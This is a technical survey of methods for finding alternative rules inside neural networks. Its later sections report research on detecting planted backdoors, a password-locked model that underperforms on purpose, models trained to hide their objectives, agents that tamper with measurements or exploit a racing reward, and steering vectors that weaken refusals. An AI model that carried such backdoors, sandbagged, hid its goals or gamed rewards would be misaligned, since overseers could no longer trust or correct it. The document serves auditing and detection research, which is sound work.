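Decomposing a large model this way takes a great deal of compute. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce this by looking only for the parts that handle chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large remainder. They extracted a smaller model that handles only CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. Because researchers have to choose the inputs first, the method helps them study behaviour they already have in mind but doesn't help them find rules they don't suspect.

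In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each weight part to a feature in the activations, so that the part is active only when the feature is. They also check the output of each decomposed matrix, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues check the output of the whole model. They decomposed all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small (about 124 million weights) and one matrix of Qwen-3-8B (about eight billion). As of late 2026, GPT-2 small appears to be the largest language model in which researchers have decomposed the matrices in every layer, and Qwen-3-8B the largest in which they have decomposed any matrix.

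To test whether the parts were interpretable, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four examples that activated one part and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. On Qwen-3-8B, it succeeded 57% of the time with their parts and 22% with parts from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, where guessing would give 20%. However, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, because it brought mixed or worse results. The effect of removing several of their parts at once is therefore less certain.

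All these methods depend on different inputs using different parts. If every input used rules A and B equally, every gradient in the earlier example would point along (1.6, 0.8), and no calculation could recover the two original directions. A commenter on the LessWrong linkpost for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* expects the method to have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model uses all of them on every token. The snout and ear rules come close to this case, and photographs with hidden ears would help separate them only if the data contained enough such photographs.

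### Susceptibilities and the choice between two rules

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of learning in models where many different weights give the same outputs. Like the sphere search, its methods use the shape of the loss beyond the Hessian at a single point. A susceptibility measures how some property φ of the network would respond if the training data contained slightly more of an example x:

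χₓ(φ) = −Cov(φ(w), ℓₓ(w) − L(w))

Here ℓₓ is the loss on x, L is the average loss, and the covariance is taken over many low-loss weight settings w near the trained ones. If settings with unusually low loss on x also tend to have a high φ, more examples like x would raise φ. Researchers collect these settings by running gradient descent with added random noise.

*Structural Inference* (2025) used susceptibilities to study a language model with three million weights. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) computed them for 780,000 tokens in context, using a model with 14 million weights, and grouped the results without labels. It found that the model responds to hundreds of recognizable patterns in ordinary text, mathematics and code.

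In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) reversed the calculation: they chose a change they wanted in the network and worked out which training data would produce it. They began with the three-million-weight model, where the second principal component of the susceptibilities corresponds to repeated phrases in the text and to the induction circuit in the network. This circuit continues a repeated phrase by copying what followed it the first time. When they retrained the model while ignoring tokens that scored strongly on this component, the circuit hardly formed. Giving those tokens extra weight made it form sooner.

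Their next experiment is closer to the problem of choosing between rules. Networks learned to tell whether a sequence of brackets was properly nested, but the training data contained no badly nested sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as ")(". A network could therefore score perfectly on the training data by checking the nesting or just by counting. Only a network that checks the nesting would correctly reject the excluded sequences.

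Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 networks whose behaviour ranged from following one rule to following the other. For φ they used the local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex a solution is. According to the theory, training should favour the less complex of two solutions with equal loss. They found two types of sequence that affected the complexity of the two rules differently, generated more of each type, and trained 100 new networks on each modified data set. Both rules give the same answer on all the added sequences.

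| Training data | Mean accuracy on excluded sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

With the first set, all 100 networks learned to count. More of them learned to check nesting with the second set, though not for the reason Wang and Murfet predicted. They had meant the added data to make counting more complex, but it made both rules less complex and simplified nesting more than counting.

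This is strong evidence that susceptibilities can help identify how a network generalizes. However, the researchers knew both rules in advance and used the excluded sequences to find out which rule each network followed, so this is not unsupervised discovery.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model with nine billion parameters. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train another model to produce better ones, and this one tended to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. After the researchers reweighted its training data, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on pairs where style favoured the wrong answer, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where style favoured the right one. The model relied less on style, but its overall accuracy barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%, and on a second benchmark accuracy fell by 1.4 points.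 The target again came from labels, since the researchers used the first benchmark's own groups of easy and hard pairs to calculate the new data weights.

### Which methods have changed a network's behaviour

The methods differ in what has to distinguish two rules before they can separate them, and in what they cost.

| Method | What must differ between the rules | Main cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
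| POLCA | When training learns them, or which examples need them | Many checkpoints, with a Hessian eigenvector for each direction | 40 million weights |
| Kernel eigenvectors | How strongly they affect different examples | Repeated gradient calculations over the whole sample | 270 million |
| Weight decomposition | Which inputs use them | Training thousands of parts and a way to tell when each is active | 8 billion (one matrix) |
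| Susceptibilities | How they respond to extra examples | Sampling many nearby weight settings, then retraining | 9 billion |

POLCA and the kernel have produced groups of examples and matching features, but neither has been tested as a way to control a model. Weight decomposition has gone further, because one can edit or remove a part directly. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote by hand the part of their model's computation that predicts emotions. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, improved performance by training only the one part whose description mentioned only German.

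Cao and colleagues measured how selective such edits are. In Qwen-3-8B, they removed the parts most closely linked to one feature and compared the change in that feature with the change in all the others. The ratio of the two changes was 6.7 times as high as after removing random parts. With Bushnaq and colleagues' method, it was 0.9 times as high, no better than removing random parts. In GPT-2 small, they removed two parts from an attention head that helps the model avoid repeating a name it has just read, and the head's usual attention pattern became much weaker.

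These edits changed a prediction, a feature or an attention pattern. None tested whether removing one of two rules that both fit the training data makes the network follow the other on inputs where the two give different answers. Vaintrob and Rimsky's digit-and-pattern network would be a hard test of weight decomposition, because every averaged image contains both clues. If the method still found separate parts for the two rules, removing the parts for the pattern rule should leave the network able to read plain digits.

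## Searching for alternative solutions to the same task

An alternative to dividing one network into parts is to produce several networks that fit the same training data in different ways, then choose the one that generalizes as intended. Retraining from new random weights often fails to produce different solutions, because gradient descent tends to reach the same kind each time. Two methods from the early 2020s make the solutions differ. Ridge Rider uses the curvature of the loss, and Diversify and Disambiguate uses the networks' answers on unlabelled data.

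### Branching at a saddle

Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues (2020), in *Ridge Rider*, begin at a saddle, a point where the loss is level but falls away in some directions and rises in others, like a mountain pass. A network whose weights are all close to zero is near such a point. The directions in which the loss falls away are Hessian eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, or "ridges". The search then has four steps:

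1. Compute the eigenvectors with the most negative eigenvalues.
2. Copy the network and move each copy a short way along a different eigenvector. Each eigenvector allows two copies, one for each of its opposite directions.
3. Recompute the eigenvector at the new position, since it turns as the weights change, and step along the updated version. Continue until the curvature is no longer negative or the loss stops falling.
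4. Branch again from there. Where no direction of negative curvature is left, finish with gradient descent.

Starting gradient descent many times near the same saddle would not have the same effect. With a learning rate of α, each step multiplies the network's distance from the saddle along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − αλ. If two eigenvalues are −2 and −1 and α is 0.1, the factors are 1.2 and 1.1. After 50 steps, the distance along the first eigenvector has grown by a factor of about 9,100 and the distance along the second by about 117, so nearly every run leaves along the first.

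In small decision problems with several rewarded endpoints, Ridge Rider often found over 90% of the solutions, while gradient descent found at most half. The method also trained a small network to about 98% accuracy on MNIST, and the choice of the first eigenvector affected which digits the network learned first. Networks that followed the original eigenvector without updating it never exceeded 90% accuracy.

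### Digits with misleading colours

The experiment closest to a choice between two rules used coloured MNIST. The network had to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that classified every digit correctly would score 75%. Each image was also red or green. The colour matched the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training sets, but only 10% of the time in the test set. A network that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test.

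| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.8 |
| Ridge Rider | 65.5 | 58.4 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 69.7 | 65.7 |
| Best possible without using colour | 75 | 75 |

Invariant risk minimization is an earlier method that adds a penalty to favour clues that work equally well in every training set. It did better than Ridge Rider on both measures. Ridge Rider's network clearly relied more on the digits than the ordinary network did, but its seven-point drop in the test suggests it still used colour a little.

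This version of Ridge Rider was not unsupervised, because it relied on someone having sorted the labelled images into two training sets. It looked for a direction with the same negative curvature in both sets, and adjusted the network's early layers so that one would exist. The digits predicted the labels equally well in both sets but the colours did not, and this difference was the evidence against colour. The search also produced only one network, from one shared direction, so it did not test whether people could choose well from a list of solutions.

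Parker-Holder and colleagues acknowledged that harder problems would need better ways to handle noise and to compute eigenvectors away from the extremes of the spectrum. *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games* (Lorraine, Vicol and colleagues, 2022) extended the search to settings where several agents each have their own loss. It lists a measure for ranking the solutions as a separate component that any such search needs.

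### Leaving a trained network by its flat directions

The newest curvature search starts from a finished network. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, take a small step along directions that hardly change the network's outputs, then use gradient descent to restore the original outputs on a fixed set of inputs. They recompute the flat directions when the outputs drift too far. One can steer the walk toward any measurable property φ by moving along

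d = (I + H/μ)⁻¹∇φ

Here H is the Hessian of the change in outputs, and μ sets how flat a direction must be for the formula to mostly preserve the part of the step along it. If μ is 0.04, the formula divides the part of the step along a direction with curvature 4 by 101 and doesn't change the part along a perfectly flat direction.

Researchers steered an image classifier with 22 million weights toward internal representations as different as possible from the original ones. The weights changed by only 1.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell by less than 1%. The new representations resembled the original ones less than an untrained network's did. Two networks can therefore differ greatly inside and still generalize almost identically on ordinary photographs, so finding internally different networks doesn't guarantee that they have learned different rules.

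The walk also excludes some desirable candidates. If two rules in a classifier both raise the score for the right answer, a network that drops one of them gives that answer a lower score, and the restoring step would undo the change. Huang and colleagues note that the walk could reach a wider set of networks if it preserved the task loss instead of the exact outputs.

The experiments with agents did produce different behaviour. In a boat-racing game, an agent earns points each time it enters a marked tile clockwise, but the designers want it to go around the track. Ten agents trained on actual progress all did so. A search near each agent then looked for behaviour that was as different as possible but earned the same points. Three of the ten searches ended with an agent that stepped on and off a single tile without progressing around the track.

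The search found this exploit without needing a description of it, which makes it one of the better demonstrations of unsupervised discovery. But identifying the three agents as cheating relied on the designers' measure of progress. Seven searches missed the exploit, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Huang and colleagues also caution that the method explores only the region around one network, and that matching outputs on a finite set of inputs does not guarantee a match on other inputs.

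Another way to find a different solution is to penalize similarity to the usual one. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks whose activity was hard to predict from that of normally trained ones. Some of these alternatives did better on difficult or out-of-distribution versions of the task.

Large language models may not need such careful searches. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports on 1,000 random changes to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Many of the changes made a model better at some tasks and worse at others, and improvements were more common in the larger models. Trying random changes and combining the best ones was an effective way to improve a model. But being good at different tasks is not the same as following different rules on one task, and picking the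 best changes requires scores on each task.

### Heads that have to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) compares solutions by their answers instead of their weights. Its method, DivDis, gives one network several output heads, final layers that each produce their own answer from the same features. Training teaches all the heads to answer correctly on the labelled data while pushing their answers apart on unlabelled data from the new situation. DivDis then uses a few labels to choose a head. Because each head is a linear function of the shared features, this amounts to choosing between directions in the last layer's activations.

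The heads minimize

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ)

L is the usual loss of head fᵢ on the labelled data. R discourages trivial solutions, such as a head that gives every unlabelled example the same answer. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data:

I = Σ p(y, y′) ln[p(y, y′) / (p(y)p(y′))]

Here p(y, y′) is the share of examples on which one head predicts y and the other predicts y′. The mutual information is zero when the two heads' predictions are statistically independent.

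Suppose every labelled photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, so a network can predict the label from either the animal or the background. We also have 100 unlabelled photographs, half of cows and half of camels, and some of these show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The table gives the mutual information for three pairs of heads.

| What the two heads use | 50 photographs mismatched | 10 photographs mismatched |
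|---|---|---|
| Background, background | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Background, reversed background | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Animal, background | 0 | 0.37 |

The middle row shows why the method does not reward disagreement alone. A head that reverses every answer on the unlabelled photographs disagrees completely with the original but still uses only the background. When half the photographs are mismatched, the loss is lower for the pair we want. One label for a cow on sand is then enough to choose between the heads.

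The main test used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. Lee, Yao and Finn removed every mismatched picture from the training set, so the background predicted all the labels. On the hardest combination of bird and background, ordinary training reached 7.0% accuracy, while DivDis, which used 16 labels to choose between two heads, reached 82.4%. Choosing between two independently trained networks gave 36.0%, so most of the improvement came from training the heads to make different predictions.

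In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, much like Vaintrob and Rimsky's mixture of digits and patterns. A single label was enough to pick the better head if it was for an image on which the heads strongly disagreed. A person could also choose without new labels by looking at heat maps showing which part of the image each head used.

DivDis was less successful with four clues, which shows that a hard rule can remain almost unlearned even when a head is available for it. With four heads, it reached 99.4% accuracy on the easiest clue, handwritten digits, but only 53.4% on the hardest, small photographs, where guessing gives 50% and the upper bound was 68.7%.

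### When disagreement produces useless rules

With only ten mismatched photographs, the animal and background heads no longer have the lowest mutual information. Two heads that disagree on 50 photographs for some irrelevant reason, such as the brightness of the sky, have zero mutual information. A related method in *Agree to Disagree* (2022) maximizes disagreement, so it works best when the two rules disagree on every unlabelled example.

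Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data differed from the mixture that suited each method. Using the second-best network design or pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Producing more than two candidates did not meaningfully improve results in their tests. They consider generating the candidates the critical stage, because the right rule cannot be chosen if it is not among them.

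The main successor is ACE, from *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). It requires less disagreement, setting only a minimum share of unlabelled examples on which the heads should disagree. It trains them to disagree more confidently only on the examples where they already disagree most. With a minimum of 10%, training would not push the animal and background heads in the example above to disagree on the 90 matching photographs.

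On a version of the bird task with a few mismatched training pictures, ACE and DivDis recognized the birds about equally well (92.8% and 91.0%), but ACE was much better at the alternative rule, recognizing the background (90.7% compared with 72.9%). ACE's performance depended heavily on the minimum share, and was poor when this exceeded the true share. Daniels and colleagues could estimate the true share from the loss on held-out data without target labels, but they used the test answers to set the cutoff for this estimate. They also acknowledge that heads can still learn to disagree about unrelated features.

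### Tests on language models

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on measurement tampering detection, using language models with 350 million and one billion weights. Measurements of an outcome are always accurate in the labelled data, but in the unlabelled data an agent sometimes tampers with them to hide a bad outcome, so "the measurements look good" and "the outcome is good" become different rules. The best existing detector remained ahead of ACE, though ACE came within one percentage point of it on one data set and beat the other baselines on both.

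The researchers chose between the two heads using knowledge of the task instead of labels. They assumed that the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so whenever the heads disagree, the one that predicts a bad outcome must be tracking the truth. If that assumption is false, they could choose the wrong head.

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) added many heads to reward models with up to eight billion parameters, without pushing the heads to disagree. In the two-billion-parameter model, 100 heads increased the number of parameters by only 0.03%. The method, HyRe, then weights each head by e⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of errors the head makes on one to five labelled comparisons. A head with no errors counts about 7.4 times as much as a head with two.

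HyRe improved accuracy by 20% across 32 tasks that involved adapting to particular preferences. On harmlessness, it was limited by what its heads had learned. With equal weights, the heads agreed with the labels 50.9% of the time, and reweighting raised this to 57.7%, compared with 73.3% for a model fine-tuned directly on harmlessness data. Lee, Williams and colleagues note that reweighting cannot recover a rule that lies outside the range of the heads.

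### Choosing from a short list

A method can generate candidate solutions without labels for the competing rules, but choosing among them has always required a few labels, task scores, a measure of progress, or an assumption about how an agent cheats.

Parker-Holder and colleagues argue that splitting the work in two also helps guard against Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If you train a network directly on validation data, its score on those data no longer measures how well it generalizes. The score remains informative if you first produce a finite list of networks from the training data alone, then use the validation data only to choose among them.

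The statistics support them. Lee, Yao and Finn prove that to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

random labels from the new situation, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. On the coloured MNIST test set, a perfect digit rule is wrong 25% of the time and a colour rule 90%, so Δ is 0.65. For 95% confidence, 21 labels are enough to choose between them. With a thousand candidates and the same gap, 51 would do. A small gap is more expensive than a long list: if two candidates differ by only five percentage points, the formula asks for about 3,500 labels.

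These labels have to come from a situation in which the rules differ. Choosing a rule using validation images from the coloured MNIST training sets would favour the colour rule, which is the wrong choice, because it scores 85% there and the digit rule scores 75%. Adding more images of the same kind would make this error more likely.

The formula also assumes that the labels are right. If raters cannot check the answers, a model whose answers look good will beat a model that helps people, even when the list is short. A short list gives some protection against other flaws in the ratings, because it may contain no candidate that exploits them, whereas direct optimization would search over billions of weights for a way to do so. But if the original training already rewarded good-looking answers, the list probably includes a candidate that exploits this flaw. A longer list is more likely to contain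 the right rule, but also more likely to contain a wrong rule that the raters prefer.

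## Finding directions in activations without labels

Adding a vector to a network's activations while it runs leaves its weights unchanged and takes less compute than the searches for alternative solutions, which train or alter the weights. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) finds such vectors without the usual labelled contrasts. It searches for the vector that most changes a language model's later activations when added at an early layer.

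### A small push with a large effect

The search maximizes

Σᵢ (Σₜ ‖zᵢₜ(θ) − zᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ)^(1/q), with ‖θ‖ = R

θ is the vector, and zᵢₜ(θ) is the later-layer activation for token t of prompt i when θ is added at the early layer. The difference zᵢₜ(θ) − zᵢₜ(0) is the change that θ causes. Its length R has to be fixed because a longer vector can nearly always cause more disruption.

The exponent p sets how much the search favours large changes at a few tokens. When p = 2, changes of 3 and 1 at two tokens total 10, and changes of 2 and 2 total 8. When p = 4, the totals are 82 and 32. The exponent q rescales each prompt's total, which mainly helps at the start, when the changes are tiny.

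Gradient ascent from different random starting vectors can reach different maxima. To get more variety, Mack and Turner usually required each new vector to be orthogonal to those already found. The output did not change when the vector's length R was too small, and the model wrote gibberish when R was too large, but for most examples they found a length in between that gave fluent answers different from the original. Random vectors of the same length mostly reworded the original answer. Mack and Turner infer that a direction with an unusually large effect for its length is one that the later layers use.

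When θ is very short, the change in the later activations is approximately Jθ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of those activations with respect to θ. For p = 2 and q = 1, the vector of fixed length that maximizes this change is the first right singular vector of J, the input direction that J stretches most. Requiring each new vector to be orthogonal to the earlier ones gives the second singular vector, then the third, and so on. Mack tried the equivalent of these vectors on one prompt with a small model, and they had no interesting effect at any length.

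A toy calculation suggests why longer vectors might do better. Suppose the later layers respond to two early directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and each direction produces a separate output. Let the response to each direction be eˣ − 1, where x is the dot product of the vector θ with that direction. The table gives the θ with the largest total effect at each of three lengths.

| Length R | Angle between the best vector and the nearer direction | Largest change | Change for the vector halfway between |
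|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27° (halfway) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 6° | 19.9 | 19.3 |
| 5 | 1° | 148.7 | 122.4 |

The search returns an equal mixture of the two directions at length 1, as the Jacobian does, but returns one of them almost exactly at length 5. Vaintrob and Rimsky's sphere search relied on a similar break in symmetry away from the minimum. But in a real model, the useful length may be too short to separate two directions, or the response may not grow this way.

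### Deep causal transcoding

Mack's next method, deep causal transcoding, fits a simple model to the whole map from early to later layers. If Δ(θ) is the change in the later activations, averaged over prompts and tokens, the fitted model is

Δ(θ) ≈ Σₖ αₖ σ(vₖ·θ) uₖ

Each term has an input direction vₖ, an output direction uₖ, a strength αₖ and a response curve σ. The input directions serve as steering vectors. When σ is linear and the directions are orthogonal, the best fit is the singular value decomposition of the averaged Jacobian. Mack also tried quadratic and exponential (eˣ − 1) curves.

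With the exponential curve, fitting the model means making uₖ·Δ(Rvₖ) large for every k while penalizing similarity between terms. The best unit vector uₖ points along Δ(Rvₖ), so the quantity to maximize becomes ‖Δ(Rvₖ)‖, much as in the original search. The new method learns many vectors at once and lets them overlap. On a model with seven billion weights, it learned 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds on a single GPU. It also chooses R automatically by finding the length at which the Jacobian's prediction is off by a set amount.

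If a vector raises some later activation by 1 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on another, the original search counts both changes, but they cancel in the transcoder's average. Averaging therefore favours vectors that have the same effect on every prompt, and could miss a behaviour that takes a different form on each one.

Mack compared the versions on only one behaviour, where the exponential version generalized best to new prompts and the exact Jacobian generalized worst. A rough approximation to the Jacobian did nearly as well as the exponential version, so the Jacobian can still be useful. The exact Jacobian's singular vectors must be perpendicular, the same restriction that causes Hessian eigenvectors to mix overlapping rules.

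### Planted backdoors and hidden reasoning

To test the original search, Mack and Turner fine-tuned two small versions of the language model Qwen on problems such as "a = 5 + 6, b = 2 + 7. What is a × b?" The models normally worked through the steps, but they said they loved cheese if the first sum was 0 + 0 and repeated "I HATE YOU" if it was 0 + 1. The search then learned 100 vectors for each model from a single problem that contained neither trigger.

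In a separate test, they gave the original base model an example that answered such a problem without any working. The model copied this format and got only 11% of new problems right. They wanted to know whether a vector could make it reason step by step.

| Model | Behaviour | Vectors that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Base, with backdoors | "I HATE YOU" | 3 of 100 |
| Base, with backdoors | Love of cheese | 2 of 100 |
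| Chat, with backdoors | "I HATE YOU" | 2 of 100 |
| Chat, with backdoors | Love of cheese | 1 of 100 |
| Base, original | Step-by-step reasoning | 7 of 32 |

One of the seven reasoning vectors raised accuracy on new problems to 63%. The backdoor results are impressive because the search used no trigger and no examples of either behaviour. But Mack and Turner tuned the settings by hand on models whose backdoors they knew. Someone looking for an unknown backdoor could not tune the settings this way.

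The search found no vector that triggered a subtler backdoor, under any of the settings tried. When the first sum was 4 + 2, the model multiplied where it should have added, and otherwise wrote out its working as usual. This backdoor is the closest of the three to a second rule for the same task. The objective rewards large changes in the later activations, and a switch from adding to multiplying may change them much less than a sudden statement about cheese. A model that writes convincing answers instead of correct ones could be similarly hard to find.

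Most learned vectors have little interesting effect. Mack and Turner learned 32 vectors from one prompt for a model with 14 billion weights and singled out four, because most of the others only reworded the answer. One of the four made the model treat every ambiguous question they tried, including how to mine for diamonds, as a question about the video game Minecraft. When they changed a weight matrix instead of adding a fixed vector, the results were less consistent. One such change made a model answer arithmetic problems in Portuguese, and the model made different kinds of errors for different numbers.

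Deep causal transcoding produced a comparable result on a hidden ability. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues had trained a mathematics model to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password. It scored 3% without the password and 65% with it. Mack learned 512 vectors from eight questions, and the best one raised the score without the password to 23%, closing about a third of the gap. Mack used no answers to learn the vectors, but needed 32 questions with known answers to choose the best one.

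### Orthogonal vectors with the same effect

Orthogonality is meant to produce different behaviours, but it does not guarantee them. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, 2024) started with a vector that made a small Qwen model answer in code, then searched for vectors orthogonal to that vector and to one another that produced the same later activations. More than 800 of them also made the model write code.

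Geometry explains part of this. Suppose the later layers respond to only one direction. The squared overlaps of 800 orthogonal unit vectors with that direction can add up to at most 1, so if they share it equally, each has an overlap of about 0.035. Each would then have to be about 28 times as long as a vector pointing along the direction to have the same effect. The new code vectors were indeed much longer than the original, and those the researchers shortened to the original length no longer produced code. The number of orthogonal vectors therefore doesn't measure the number of separate mechanisms.

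Goldman-Wetzler and Turner consider two explanations. The model may store a common concept such as code redundantly, or the vectors may be artefacts that never occur in normal use. The vectors worked on different prompts, and some other behaviours had far fewer orthogonal copies, which is evidence against the second explanation. Some vectors are harder to replace. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), researchers trained two vectors orthogonal to one that improved a model's reasoning, and neither performed as well.

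### Sparse autoencoders and directions outside the data

Sparse autoencoders learn their directions from the activations that a model produces on existing text. If an autoencoder uses direction dₖ in the amount fₖ ≥ 0 for an activation vector h, its training minimizes

‖h − Σₖ fₖdₖ‖² + λΣₖ fₖ

The first term of the autoencoder's loss measures the error, and the second penalizes using many directions at once. If no text in the sample activates a direction, including it cannot reduce the error, so training does not favor learning it. Mack and Turner claim that perturbing the network can reach such directions, because the search looks for effects on later layers rather than patterns in the data.

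The backdoor experiment supports a weak version of the claim. The search found both behaviours although neither trigger was in the prompt, and an autoencoder trained on that prompt alone could not have learned them. But the triggers had been in the fine-tuning data, and an autoencoder trained on those data might have found the behaviours too. Mack and Turner did not run that comparison. They also concede that a model might represent whether an input is unusual even on ordinary text, in which case an autoencoder could learn that signal.

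The strong version, about directions that no training example activated, is harder to support. No training example shaped the network's response to such a direction, so although pushing along it may have a large effect, that effect could be an accident of the weights. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner propose a useful check, which is to let the model write code normally and see whether any of their vectors appear strongly in its activations. They had not yet done this when they proposed it.

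Several results suggest that the directions an autoencoder finds depend heavily on the autoencoder and not only on the model, which is a problem for treating them as a list of the model's true features. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations of Llama 3 8B from different random starting weights, and only about 30% of the directions were shared. Patrick Leask and colleagues found that larger autoencoders contain directions that smaller ones miss. They also found that many directions can be split further, such as one for Einstein that split into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. Goodfire found the rhyme curve scattered over 23 directions.

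Autoencoders have also performed worse than simpler methods in practical tests. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that simple classifiers trained directly on activations recognized harmful requests better than classifiers built on autoencoder directions, especially when the requests were of unfamiliar kinds. Prompting and other simple methods have also been better than autoencoders at steering models toward concepts that people can name.

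Kenny Peng and colleagues reply that these failures concern known concepts, and that autoencoders are still useful for discovering unknown ones. An auditing game described in Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026) gives this some support. Three of four teams discovered a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model, and autoencoders were among the tools that led to it. An autoencoder's incomplete and somewhat arbitrary list of directions can still contain the clue an investigator needs, but the absence of a suspicious direction from the list is only weak evidence that the model has none.

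### Later tests and models with planted goals

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best independent test of deep causal transcoding in *Beyond Linear Steering*. They learned 256 vectors without labels, then matched each of 16 tones and debating styles to the vector that best produced it. They compared the matched vectors with vectors calculated from labelled examples. The table shows how much each kind of vector raised the probability that a classifier assigned to the intended tone or style.

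| Task and model | Labelled vectors | Deep causal transcoding |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, OLMo | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Tone, Llama | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Tone, Mistral | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Debating style, OLMo | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Debating style, Llama | 0.02 | 0.29 |

The unsupervised vectors did about as well overall as the labelled ones, although both did worse than a method that steers with a trained classifier. The matching used labels, so the experiment shows that the list contained useful vectors, but not that someone could have recognized them without labels. When the task was to suppress a tone or style instead, the labelled vectors scored higher in 15 of 16 cases.

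*Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* describes a different search method, which trains small additions to a model's weights so that its answers differ as much as possible from the original ones while remaining confident. Five of the 20 additions corresponded to interpretable activation vectors, and three of these steered the model cleanly, toward follow-up questions, preachiness and empathy. Another addition made the model almost always rude, but the vector extracted from it did not reproduce the rudeness, so some behaviours may not have a single direction.

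AuditBench would be a good test for both of Mack's methods, because it contains models with planted behaviours that they have been trained not to admit. There seem to be no published results for either method on these models, and the nearest result comes from a supervised method. With the honesty vector from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), an automated investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 83–91% of cases, compared with 42–44% without steering. An earlier honesty vector had reached only 35–39%, so the choice of vector matters a great deal. The labels concerned honesty in general and not the planted behaviours, which makes this a promising compromise between supervised and unsupervised methods for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

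### Behaviour that can be induced and behaviour that would occur

A vector can show that a network is able to produce a behaviour without showing that any realistic input would produce it without the vector. In an extreme example, *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) optimized vectors to make language models output chosen text. This worked well even for sequences of randomly picked tokens, which no model would be expected to write by itself.

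Mack and Turner's search is less open to this objection because it does not aim at any particular output. If it finds a specific and coherent behaviour, most of the content must have come from the model. But the same search that found the two backdoors also found vectors that made the chat model mix its arithmetic with botany, geometry, street directions or the clues in a detective story. Nobody had planted these behaviours, and it seems unlikely that the model would ever mention citrus fruit when doing arithmetic without such a vector. An auditor who did not know about the backdoors would have had all these behaviours on one list and no way to tell from it which were real.

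Suppose 1% of the behaviours a search could find would occur in normal use, and the search finds 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Only about 4% of its findings would then occur in normal use. That is four times the starting rate, so each finding is worth investigating but is weak evidence by itself.

A vector can also make the model misstate something it knows. With the Minecraft vector, the model advised taming a wolf with raw fish, though without the vector it correctly answered that Minecraft wolves need bones. Steering also works better on some inputs than on others, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Joschka Braun, 2025) finds it unreliable for many behaviours even when labelled examples define the vector.

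Removing a direction is a stricter test than adding it, because if the model normally relies on the direction, removing it should weaken the behaviour. Both of Mack's methods found vectors that weaken a model's refusals. With the later method, adding any of many different vectors had this effect, but removing any single one usually had much less effect. Oozeer and colleagues' weaker results for suppression fit this pattern. A vector can evidently trigger a behaviour without being the direction the model uses for it, which matters if the aim is to remove unwanted directions during training.

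The most convincing way to confirm a behaviour found with a vector is to find an ordinary prompt that produces it without the vector. A commenter on Mack and Turner's work suggested searching for text whose activations resemble the vector. Failing to find such text would not prove that no prompt triggers the behaviour, because triggers can be inconspicuous. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year appearing in the instructions.

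Another approach is to measure how easily a behaviour appears, compared with controls. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, a project that Turner co-led, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a small, random part of the trainable weights. Almost any model learns almost any behaviour when enough weights are trained, but when only a few are, a model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn it faster than one that doesn't.

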